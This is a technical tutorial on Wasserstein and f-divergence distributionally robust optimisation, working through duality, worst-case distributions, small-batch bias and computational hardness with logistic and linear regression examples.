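# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation: what makes it tractable, with logistic and linear regression worked through

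## Learning against the worst distribution near the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of fitting a model, or making any other decision from data, when the probability distribution behind the data is unknown. It has roots in statistics, operations research and control theory. The usual way to fit a model is to pick the one with the lowest average loss on the training points. In DRO, the modeller first defines a set of distributions that resemble the training data, then picks the model whose worst-case expected loss over that set is lowest. In Wasserstein DRO, the set contains the distributions one can produce by moving the training points, or fractions of them, a short distance on average.

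### Average training loss and why it disappoints

The training data consist of N points. Each point z = (x, y) has a vector x of d numerical features and a label y. A linear model has a vector β of coefficients, one per feature, and bases its prediction on the weighted sum β·x. A loss ℓ(β, z) measures how badly the model with coefficients β does on the point z.

Logistic regression, where the label y is +1 or −1, uses the log loss, log(1 + exp(−y β·x)). This loss is close to zero when β·x is large and has the same sign as y, and it grows almost linearly when β·x is large and has the opposite sign. For example, it is very nearly 10 when y = 1 and β·x = −10. Linear regression, where y can be any number, uses either the absolute loss |y − β·x| or the squared loss (y − β·x)². An error of 10 gives an absolute loss of 10 and a squared loss of 100.

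Ordinary fitting picks the β that minimises the average training loss, (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(β, zᵢ). This is the expected loss under the empirical distribution P̂, which puts weight 1/N on each training point. But the modeller cares about the expected loss under the true distribution P, which can differ from the training average.

Sampling error is one. If someone fixes β in advance, its training loss equals its true expected loss on average over all the training sets that chance might have produced. But nobody fixes β in advance. The modeller chooses it after seeing the sample, and so tends to end up with a β that happens to look good on those particular N points. Write L̂(β) for the training loss, L(β) for the true expected loss and β̂ for the fitted coefficients. Then

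E[min L̂(β)] ≤ min E[L̂(β)] = min L(β) ≤ L(β̂),

where both expectations run over possible training sets. The training loss is too low on average and the true loss of the fitted model is never below the best achievable. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give this short argument under the name that decision analysts use for the effect, the optimiser's curse.

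Suppose a model predicts a single constant, the loss is squared error, and the labels have variance σ². The constant that fits N training points best is the sample mean of their labels. On average, its training loss is (1 − 1/N)σ² and its loss on a new label is (1 + 1/N)σ². With ten points, these are 0.9σ² and 1.1σ². In linear regression with d coefficients, the gap between training loss and loss on new data grows roughly in proportion to d/N, so it is largest when there are few data points and many features.

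More data shrink this gap but do not help with shifted data, where new points come from a different distribution than the training points. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), most models predicted sepsis with an accuracy of 0.988 on test data like the training data and about 0.925 on shifted data. The comparison included three variants of DRO, and their accuracy fell just as far. A worst-case guarantee covers only the distributions in the chosen set, so the choice of set matters a great deal.

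Newer models have the same weakness. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine large pretrained models for tabular data on three real datasets. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It dropped by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift, although a few models did marginally better on shifted data. The drops were largest for predicting lead in children's blood, where the training and test children differed in household poverty. Models that scored higher on familiar data also tended to score higher on shifted data, but their drops were no smaller.

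### The min-max problem

DRO replaces the average training loss with a worst case. Let 𝒜 be the ambiguity set, the set of distributions that the modeller wants to guard against. The problem is

min over β of [ sup over Q in 𝒜 of E_Q ℓ(β, z) ],

where E_Q is the expectation when z has distribution Q, and "sup" (supremum) is the least upper bound, which is simply the maximum whenever a maximum exists. One can read this as a game. The modeller moves first and commits to β. An imaginary adversary then looks at β and picks the distribution in 𝒜 that hurts it most.

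If the true distribution P lies in 𝒜, the minimised worst-case loss is an upper bound on the fitted model's true expected loss. The appeal is that this reverses the direction of the error, since the minimised loss can overestimate the true expected loss but not underestimate it.

The choice of 𝒜 determines how cautious the fitted model is. If 𝒜 contains only P̂, the problem reduces to ordinary fitting. If it contains every distribution on some region of possible points, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst point in the region, and the fitted model may be too cautious to be useful. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) write in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that the set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence but small enough to exclude pathological ones.

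Early work fixed a few moments of the distribution. Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order, commonly regarded as the start of the field, allowed every demand distribution with a given mean and variance. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, and a modeller with plenty of data could rule many of them out. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the now common alternative of taking all distributions within some radius of P̂. The modeller can shrink the radius as data accumulate, and in the limit the problem becomes ordinary minimisation under the true distribution. This approach requires a measure of the distance between two distributions.

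### Two measures of difference between distributions

An f-divergence compares probabilities point by point. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For distributions Q and P̂ that give point i the probabilities qᵢ and p̂ᵢ, the divergence is

D(Q, P̂) = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ f(qᵢ / p̂ᵢ).

The function f(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / p̂ᵢ), and f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, Σᵢ (qᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / p̂ᵢ. Suppose P̂ has weight 1/2 on each of two points and Q has weights 1/4 and 3/4 on the same points. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then about 0.13 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, however far apart the two points are. Both divergences are infinite if Q puts any probability on a point outside the training set.

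The Wasserstein distance depends on where the points lie. The standard picture is of two piles of earth, each of total weight one, and of the cheapest way to reshape one into the other. A plan for the move is a coupling: a joint distribution π(z, z') that records how much probability travels from z' to z. Its totals must match at both ends, so that the amount leaving each z' is what P̂ had there and the amount arriving at each z is what Q needs there. The transport cost c(z, z') is the price of moving one unit of probability from z' to z. With the price set to the p-th power of the distance, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

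Wₚ(Q, P̂) = ( min over couplings π of E_π ‖z − z'‖ᵖ )^(1/p).

A case small enough to do by hand has all the ingredients. Let P̂ put 1/2 on the number 0 and 1/2 on the number 2, and let Q put 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 3. Once we fix the amount a that stays at 0, the totals determine the rest of the coupling:

| | to 0 | to 3 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | a | 1/2 − a | 1/2 |
| from 2 | 1/4 − a | 1/4 + a | 1/2 |
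| total | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

No entry may be negative, so a lies between 0 and 1/4. For order 1, the cost is 3(1/2 − a) + 2(1/4 − a) + 1(1/4 + a) = 9/4 − 4a. This is smallest at a = 1/4, which leaves as much mass as possible in place, so W₁ = 5/4. For order 2, we square the distances, and the cost becomes 9(1/2 − a) + 4(1/4 − a) + (1/4 + a) = 23/4 − 12a. The same plan is best and gives a cost of 11/4, so W₂ = √(11/4) ≈ 1.66.

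For order infinity, each plan is measured by its longest move, however little probability moves that far, and W∞ is the smallest such value over all plans. Here every plan must move at least a quarter of the probability from 0 to 3, so W∞ = 3.

The distance rose with p, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann prove that it never falls as p increases. For fixed ε, the Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions Q with Wₚ(Q, P̂) ≤ ε, therefore gets smaller as p increases. The difference is large for rare, far-off events. With 100 training points and ε = 0.1, if the adversary moves only one point, which carries probability 0.01, that point can travel up to 10 when p = 1, 1 when p = 2, and 0.1 when p = ∞. When p = ∞, however, all the other points can move by 0.1 as well.

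The transport cost can differ between parts of a data point, and an infinite cost forbids a move. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) assign an infinite cost to changing the label y, so their adversary can shift only the features. The choice of which changes to allow, and at what cost, strongly affects how hard a particular problem is to solve.

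### Norms, dual norms and slopes

The distance between two points is the norm of their difference, where a norm measures the length of a vector. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. For β = (3, −4), these are 7, 5 and 4.

Now let the adversary move the features by a vector v of length at most 1. How much can the weighted sum β·x change? The answer is the dual norm of β,

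‖β‖∗ = max { β·v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }.

If we measure the move in the ℓ∞ norm, every feature can shift by up to 1 at once. For β = (3, −4), the best move is v = (1, −1), which raises β·x by 7, the ℓ1 norm of β. If we use the ℓ1 norm, the sizes of the shifts can add up to at most 1, so the best move shifts only the feature with the largest coefficient in absolute value. That move, v = (0, −1), raises β·x by 4, the ℓ∞ norm of β. So the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, since the best move of Euclidean length 1 points along β and raises β·x by 5, the ℓ2 norm of β. By scaling, a move of length t changes β·x by at most t‖β‖∗.

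The effect on the loss depends on how steep the loss is. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L such that its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. As a function of β·x, the absolute loss has slope 1 or −1, and the log loss has a slope whose absolute value is always below 1 but gets arbitrarily close to it. Both losses therefore have Lipschitz constant ‖β‖∗ as functions of the features. If only the features can move, each unit of probability that travels a distance t adds at most t‖β‖∗ to the expected loss, so no distribution within W₁ distance ε of the training data can raise the expected loss by more than ε‖β‖∗.

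The squared loss has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit. With p = 1, the adversary can move probability ε/t a distance t and keep the new distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the original. The loss at that distance is of order t², so the expected loss rises by order εt, which is unbounded because t can be arbitrarily large. Stefansson and colleagues therefore exclude every order below 2 from their study of the squared loss.

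### What "tractable" means, and where the method came from

In the min-max problem, the adversary chooses among infinitely many distributions. Whether a computer can solve the problem depends on whether we can rewrite it, ideally as a finite convex program, which minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function of finitely many variables over a convex region. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Every local minimum of a convex program is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the objective cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. The simplest convex programs are linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints.

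A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows at most polynomially with its size, here measured by N and d. Such algorithms exist for most convex programs of practical interest. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless all of those problems do, that is, unless P = NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and some NP-hard problems are manageable at moderate size.

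The Wasserstein distance is easy to compute in some cases and intractable in others. Between two distributions with finitely many points, it is a linear program, like the table above with more rows and columns. But the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues cites a proof that the distance from a uniform distribution on a cube to a distribution with just two points is #P-hard to compute, which is at least as bad as NP-hard. Every Wasserstein ball of positive radius contains continuous distributions, so even checking whether a given distribution belongs to the ball can be intractable.

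Georg Pflug and David Wozabal introduced Wasserstein ambiguity sets in 2007 for choosing investment portfolios, with a finite list of possible outcomes. The first methods for continuous outcomes led to non-convex programs that needed global optimisation, which took considerable computation and did not guarantee finding the true optimum. From 2015 onwards, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Chaoyue Zhao and Yongpei Guan, used duality to show that many optimisation problems with Wasserstein ambiguity sets are equivalent to finite convex programs, some of them linear.

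## What f-divergence and Wasserstein sets can contain

### Reweighting the training points

Since the Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences are infinite for any distribution that leaves the training set, a ball around P̂ contains only reweighted versions of the training data. A distribution Q within a finite radius ρ consists of weights q₁, …, q_N on the N training points. Write ℓᵢ for the current model's loss on training point i. The adversary solves

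max Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ subject to qᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and (1/N) Σᵢ f(N qᵢ) ≤ ρ.

This is a convex program in N variables. The features and labels matter only through the N losses, so solving it doesn't require knowing how the loss behaves anywhere else.

Duality makes the problem smaller still. Replace the last two constraints with prices, λ per unit of divergence and η per unit of total weight. Once the prices are fixed, the weights no longer interact, and finding each one is a problem in a single variable. The solution uses the conjugate of f, which is f*(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of st − f(t), and the worst-case loss equals

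min over λ ≥ 0 and η of [ λρ + η + (λ/N) Σᵢ f*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ) ].

*Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) derives this formula. It is exact for any positive radius because P̂ then lies strictly inside the ball. If every loss is convex in β, the expression is jointly convex in β, λ and η, so the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation over all three. When the losses are linear in the decision variables, the chi-squared version is a conic quadratic program (linear apart from constraints on Euclidean lengths). The Kullback-Leibler version is not, but interior-point algorithms still solve it in polynomial time.

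For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, f*(s) = eˢ − 1. Solving for the best η leaves a single scalar:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + λ log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ) ].

The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), so they grow exponentially with the loss.

The chi-squared divergence has a closed form. Let m be the mean of the N losses and s their standard deviation. For any weights in the ball, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

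Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ − m = Σᵢ (qᵢ − 1/N)(ℓᵢ − m) ≤ s√ρ.

The weights qᵢ = (1/N)(1 + √ρ (ℓᵢ − m)/s) turn this into an equality, so the worst-case loss is m + s√ρ. These weights are valid only if none is negative, which requires √ρ ≤ s/(m − min ℓᵢ). For larger radii, m + s√ρ is still an upper bound, but the worst-case loss is lower.

A modeller could also add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average loss directly, but the resulting function of β is usually not convex. The worst-case loss is convex whenever the individual losses are, because it is a maximum of weighted sums of them.

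### Three losses worked through

Suppose there are three training points with losses 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 14/3. With a chi-squared radius of 0.1, the worst-case loss is 3 + √(0.1 × 14/3) ≈ 3.68. The adversary's weights are about 0.24, 0.28 and 0.48 instead of one third each. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 gives almost the same answer, about 3.70. (For small changes in the weights, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is roughly half the chi-squared divergence.)

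As the radius grows, the weight on the lowest loss falls, reaching zero at ρ = 7/6, where the worst case is 5⅓. At ρ = 2, all the weight is on the third point and the worst case is 6. Increasing the radius further has no effect, because a weighted average of 1, 2 and 6 cannot exceed 6. With N points, a chi-squared radius of N − 1 or a Kullback-Leibler radius of log N is enough to put all the weight on one point.

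### Large training sets and the bias of small batches

With millions of training points, computing every loss before each change to β is slow. Ordinary fitting avoids this with stochastic gradient descent, which draws a small random batch of training points at each step and moves β to lower the batch's average loss. On average, the batch gradient equals the gradient over all the training points.

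The dual is also an average over training points, but stochastic gradient descent is hard to apply to it because λ appears in a denominator and the gradients vary wildly as λ approaches zero. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, report that the method failed on the dual in extensive simulations, even when they kept λ above a slowly shrinking bound. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2018), in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that λ was likely to approach zero in practice.

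Namkoong and Duchi instead treat the problem as a game between β and the weights. In each round, the algorithm draws a training point i with probability qᵢ and adjusts β to lower the loss on that point. It then raises qᵢ by an amount proportional to ℓᵢ/qᵢ, where dividing by qᵢ compensates for how often the point is drawn. A projection step then brings the weights back into the ball. For the chi-squared divergence, this projection can change every weight, but a search tree that stores partial sums lets it run in time of order log N. Very small weights would make ℓᵢ/qᵢ very large, so the algorithm also keeps each weight above a fixed fraction of 1/N.

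This algorithm works best when the radius is of order 1/N. If the radius stays fixed as N grows, the algorithm has a worse guarantee than a method that computes all N losses at every step, as Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their simpler method draws a batch of n points, finds the worst-case weights within the batch, and uses them to weight the gradients.

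The difficulty is that the worst-case loss of a batch is, on average, lower than the worst-case loss of the full training set. For the three losses with ρ = 0.1, the full worst case is 3.68. A batch of one point has nothing to reweight, so its worst-case loss is that point's loss, and the average over batches is 3. For batches of two, drawn with replacement, the average is about 3.35. In general, the full problem has one best pair of dual variables (λ, η), but each batch has its own, and the average of the batch minima can't exceed the minimum of the average. The same inequality produces the optimiser's curse. Since the batch objective is biased, its gradients are generally biased too.

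Levy and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n), up to constants, for a chi-squared ball. If the modeller subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the adversary's objective instead of imposing a radius, the gap shrinks as 1/n. The number of gradient evaluations needed for a given accuracy then doesn't depend on N or d. In their experiments, the bias was negligible for most batches of more than about ten points.

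The largest experiment trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using features from a pretrained neural network. With the subtracted chi-squared term, batches of 5,000 came within 2% of the best training loss in 16.5 minutes, whereas using the whole training set at each step took 380 minutes. The experiment also included an estimator that combines batches of different sizes to imitate a very large batch. This estimator has the best theoretical guarantee, but its gradients were so noisy that it did not get within 2% before the run ended.

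### The same points with a Wasserstein ball

Now suppose the three training points are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is |z|, so the losses are again 1, 2 and 6. This loss has Lipschitz constant 1, so no distribution within W₁ distance ε of the data can raise the expected loss by more than ε. Moving every point to the right by ε raises it by exactly ε, so the worst-case loss is 3 + ε, which exceeds the largest training loss, 6, when ε > 3. With ε = 4, for example, moving the points to 5, 6 and 10 gives a mean loss of 7, which is impossible in a Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared set of any radius.

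The Wasserstein ball also contains reweighted data. The chi-squared adversary's weights of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.48 move some probability from 1 and 2 to 6. The resulting distribution is at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.68 from the data, equal to the rise in expected loss, so it is also a worst case in the Wasserstein ball of that radius. The farthest reweighting moves all the probability to 6, at a distance of (5 + 4 + 0)/3 = 3, so a ball of radius 3 contains every possible reweighting of these points. But moving each point by 0.001 gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance 0.001 that no Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball contains.

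The upper bound on the true expected loss is guaranteed only if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution P. If P is continuous, it gives zero probability to any N points, so its Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences from P̂ are infinite however large N is. Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2019 tutorial that the Wasserstein distance of order p between P and P̂ is finite whenever P has a finite p-th moment. A Wasserstein ball around P̂ therefore contains P if its radius is large enough, though in high dimensions the radius may have to be large.

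Reweighting can still protect against sampling error when P lies outside the ball. If the chi-squared radius is r/N for some constant r, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus s√(r/N), which has the same form as the upper end of a confidence interval. Namkoong and Duchi explain that, under suitable conditions, the probability that the minimised worst-case loss is at least the lowest achievable true loss tends, as N grows, to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −√r. This is about 95% for r = 2.7. This result requires new data to come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover distribution shift.

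But these balls can contain P when only finitely many outcomes are possible. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the ball is then an approximate confidence set for the outcome probabilities. With three possible outcomes and 100 samples, a chi-squared radius of about 0.06 gives 95% confidence. The approximation relies on a large sample. If a possible outcome never appears in the data, every distribution in the ball gives it zero weight, so the ball excludes P.

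### Which supports an f-divergence allows

The chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler divergences require Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P̂, meaning that any event with zero probability under P̂ also has zero probability under Q. Since P̂ is the empirical distribution, the support of Q must lie inside the training set. The two supports need not be equal, although f-divergences are often said to require this, because both divergences allow Q to give a training point zero weight. In the three-point example, putting half the weight on each of the last two points gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.5 and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.41.

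Other choices of f place different restrictions on the distributions in the set. Removing all the probability p̂ᵢ from a training point adds p̂ᵢ f(0) to the divergence. Putting probability q on a point outside the training set adds q times the growth rate of f at infinity, the limit of f(s)/s as s grows. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues lists these growth rates for the common divergences. Ben-Tal and colleagues include the J-divergence, the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler directions.

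| Divergence | f(s) | Price of emptying a training point, f(0) | Price of leaving the data, limit of f(s)/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | s log s − s + 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | (s − 1)² | 1 | infinite |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | −log s + s − 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of s − 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| J-divergence | (s − 1) log s | infinite | infinite |

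The reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence swaps the two distributions. It allows probability outside the training points but requires every training point to keep some. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, allows probability outside the training points and also lets training points have none. Of the divergences in this table, only the J-divergence requires the two distributions to have the same support.

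Even when an f-divergence stays finite as probability moves off the data points, it does not depend on how far the probability moves. Moving a tenth of the probability at each of the points 1, 2 and 6 to a single new point gives a total variation distance of 0.1 and a reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.105, whether the new point is 6.01 or a million. With the loss |z|, the worst case over either kind of ball is therefore infinite unless the modeller limits where points can go. If points must lie between 0 and 10, the worst case in a total variation ball of radius 0.1 moves a tenth of the total probability from 1 to 10. The worst-case loss is then 3.9, compared with 3.1 for an order-1 Wasserstein ball of the same radius.

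Many DRO papers add absolute continuity as a condition, whatever the divergence. With this condition, total variation sets also contain only reweightings of the data. In the example, the tenth of the probability can then move no further than 6, so the worst-case loss falls to 3.5.

The extra condition can make the worst case very hard to estimate from a sample. For example, suppose the loss is 1 in a disaster and 0 otherwise, and the true probability of a disaster is one in a million. In a total variation ball of radius 0.1 around P, the adversary can raise that probability to just over 0.1. But a sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing no disaster, and then the worst case around P̂ is zero. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, proves that no estimator can avoid this problem when f has a finite growth rate. The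 number of samples needed is at least of order one over the probability of the disaster, so no fixed sample size is enough for every P.

For bounded losses and divergences with infinite growth, Li finds a sufficient sample size that is the same for every P, because these divergences limit how much the adversary can raise the probability of a rare event. With a chi-squared radius of 0.1 around P, the adversary can raise the disaster's probability from one in a million to only about 0.0003. This limit makes the worst case easier to estimate but gives less protection against a rare disaster, even for a modeller who knows P. A finite-growth divergence also has a bound that holds for every P if the modeller drops the absolute continuity condition and lets probability leave the support of P.

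### Which shifts each set suits

Reweighting suits a population whose subgroups stay the same but change in proportion. One experiment by Levy and colleagues mixed 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 600 images of typed ones. Doubling the typed share from about 1% to 2%, with equal weights inside each group, gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 from the original mixture, regardless of what the images look like. Larger changes in proportion give much larger divergences, about 24.5 if the typed share rises to one half.

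Their robust classifiers had a 17.5% to 27% lower loss on the worst subgroup than ordinary fitting with a tuned penalty on the squared coefficients, with little or no decline in average performance. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. The loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy on them rose by about four percentage points, while the average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about one point. This is decent evidence for reweighting when the training set contains distinct subgroups, although in the digit experiment it improved the log loss much more than accuracy.

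The modeller does not have to label the subgroups, which helps when nobody recorded them. But the adversary then chooses the weights from the losses alone, so it raises the weight of a mislabelled image just as readily as that of a typed digit with the same loss.

A Wasserstein ball can also represent a change in subgroup proportions, but the radius needed depends on how far apart the groups are. If typed and handwritten images were all a distance of 10 apart, doubling the typed share would require an order-1 radius of about 0.1. The same ball would allow every image to move by 0.1, or a few images to move much further. A modeller who expects only the proportions to change would be guarding against many irrelevant distributions.

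The Wasserstein ball is the natural choice when the inputs themselves change. If a recalibrated sensor adds 0.1 to every reading of a continuous quantity, the new readings will almost certainly all differ from the old ones. The Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences between the two samples are then infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. A Wasserstein ball can also include damaging events slightly beyond the range of the data, such as a demand of 7 when the largest recorded demand was 6, which reweighting the data cannot produce.

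This only helps if the distance between points reflects which changes are plausible. Without further restrictions, a Wasserstein adversary might make a price negative or give a patient an impossible combination of measurements. The modeller can exclude such points by limiting the support, or penalise some moves more than others through the transport cost. Computing the worst case is also harder than for reweighting, which needs only the N current losses. A Wasserstein adversary has to search around each training point for the best place to move it.

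## Why the Wasserstein worst case is hard to compute, and when it is not

### Infinitely many distributions

Finding the worst case means searching over the infinitely many distributions in a Wasserstein ball. Even checking whether a given distribution is in the ball may be impractical, because computing a Wasserstein distance can be #P-hard, as in the first section's example of a cube and two points.

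That example has a close relative that is easier to explain. Let each of d features be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so that the distribution gives equal weight to the 2ᵈ corners of a cube. The other distribution has two points, a and b. With squared Euclidean cost, sending corner x to a instead of b costs an extra

‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² = 2x·(b − a) + ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

The optimal plan therefore ranks the corners by the weighted sum x·(b − a) and sends those with the lowest sums to a until a has its full share. Computing the transport cost is closely tied to counting the corners whose weighted sum falls below a threshold, which is a typical #P-hard problem. With 30 features, there are over a billion corners. Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard*, proved that computing the transport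 cost remains #P-hard even if an approximate answer is good enough.

Knowing the true distribution would not remove this kind of difficulty. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that the ordinary expected loss is also #P-hard to compute, even when the data are uniform on a cube and the loss is the positive part of a linear function. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball around N training points can be easier to compute. Some distribution with finitely many points always comes as close to the worst case as one likes, so there is no need to search over arbitrary distributions.

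### From one distribution to N searches

Fix the model and write its loss as ℓ(z). Since P̂ has only N points, we can cut any coupling into N pieces. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of destinations for the probability that starts at zᵢ. The adversary's distribution is then the average of the Qᵢ, and the problem becomes

sup over Q₁, …, Q_N of (1/N) Σᵢ E_Qᵢ ℓ(z) subject to (1/N) Σᵢ E_Qᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ ≤ εᵖ.

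The objective and the constraint are both linear in the Qᵢ. The training points interact only through the shared budget εᵖ, so we replace the budget with a price. Choose any λ ≥ 0, charge the adversary λ per unit of transport, and give back λεᵖ. A distribution that respects the budget pays at most λεᵖ, so this exchange never lowers its value. The worst-case loss is therefore at most

λεᵖ + (1/N) Σᵢ E_Qᵢ [ ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ ],

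maximised over the Qᵢ. Nothing constrains the Qᵢ any more, so each one can put all its probability on the best destination for its own training point. Taking the lowest bound over all λ gives the dual problem:

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λεᵖ + (1/N) Σᵢ sup over z of [ ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ ] }.

Each supremum over z is an inner maximisation, a search for the point where the loss minus the price of getting there is highest.

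With a single training point at 0, the loss max(0, z − 1) and order 2, the inner problem of the dual is to maximise max(0, z − 1) − λz² over z. Staying at z = 0 gives 0. For z > 1 the objective is z − 1 − λz², which is highest at z = 1/(2λ), where it equals 1/(4λ) − 1. The dual is therefore the minimum over λ of λε² + max(0, 1/(4λ) − 1). For ε = 1, the minimum is 1/4, at λ = 1/4. The adversary attains this by moving a quarter of the probability to z = 2, where the loss is 1. The mean squared distance moved is then ¼ × 2² = 1, the most allowed. If all the probability moved together, it could only reach z = 1, where the loss is still 0.

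The example also shows why the worst-case distribution usually sits on a small set of points. Once we know the possible destinations, the adversary solves a linear program with N + 1 constraints, one for the probability at each training point and one for the budget. Such a program has a solution with at most N + 1 nonzero entries, so at most one training point needs its probability split between two destinations. Kuhn and colleagues recount in their 2019 tutorial that earlier proofs gave bounds of N + 3 points and then N + 2. The bound of N + 1 holds whenever some distribution attains the worst case.

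### Why the bound is exact

So far, we know only that the dual is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Strong duality means the two are equal. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) prove this in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, using little more than the geometry of a concave curve.

Let V(b) be the worst-case loss when the transport budget is b = εᵖ. If one distribution costs b₁ and another costs b₂, an equal mixture of the two costs at most (b₁ + b₂)/2 and has the average of their expected losses. So V is concave. It also never decreases, since a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does. At any b > 0 where V is finite, we can therefore draw a line through (b, V(b)) that lies on or above the whole curve. If its slope is λ, then V(b') − λb' is highest at b' = b, and

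V(b) = λb + max over b' of [ V(b') − λb' ].

The last term is the largest value an adversary can reach when a penalty with weight λ replaces the budget. This value equals the average of the N inner maximisations, so the bound is exact at this λ.

The argument requires a positive radius. Suppose the only training point is 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. If the radius is positive, the adversary can move all the probability a tiny distance and get a loss of 1. If the radius is zero, the worst-case loss is 0, but the dual still gives 1.

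Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved strong duality for order 1, with an empirical centre and a loss that is a maximum of finitely many concave functions. Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy extended the result to any centre, lower semicontinuous transport costs and upper semicontinuous losses (which, roughly, may jump up at a point but not down). Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, reached a similar generality by constructing nearly worst-case distributions directly. They assume the cost is a power of a distance but don't need the loss to be continuous. Zhang and colleagues allow any measurable cost and loss, provided that one can choose a near-best destination for each starting point in a way that makes the destination a measurable function of the starting point. This condition holds automatically when the centre is the empirical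 distribution of N training points.

These theorems show that duality is rarely the obstacle. For each fixed z, the expression ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ is linear in λ, so the dual objective is convex in λ. If the loss is also convex in β, the dual is jointly convex in β and λ. With a variable sᵢ for each inner maximisation, the dual is to minimise λεᵖ + (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ subject to sᵢ ≥ ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ for every z and every i. This replaces infinitely many variables with infinitely many constraints. The remaining difficulty is checking those constraints, which requires solving the inner maximisations.

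### When the inner search is hard

For a convex loss, the inner objective is the difference of two convex functions, so it can have many local maxima, and the search runs over all the coordinates of z. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this maximisation a key challenge in solving the dual.

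The case p = ∞ makes the hardness easy to prove. Every training point may then move by up to ε, whatever the others do, so no price is needed. The worst-case loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ max { ℓ(z) : ‖z − zᵢ‖ ≤ ε }.

Take one training point at the origin, the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 1. The adversary now maximises the loss over a box in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Let the coordinates stand for the nodes of a network, and let the loss be

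ℓ(z) = ¼ Σ (zⱼ − zₖ)²,

with one term for each pair of connected nodes. This is a convex quadratic function, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. A connection then contributes 1 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. The worst-case loss is therefore the largest number of connections that one can cut by dividing the nodes into two groups. This is the max-cut problem, one of the classic NP-hard problems. For a triangle the answer is 2, but for a network of a few hundred nodes it can be very hard to find.

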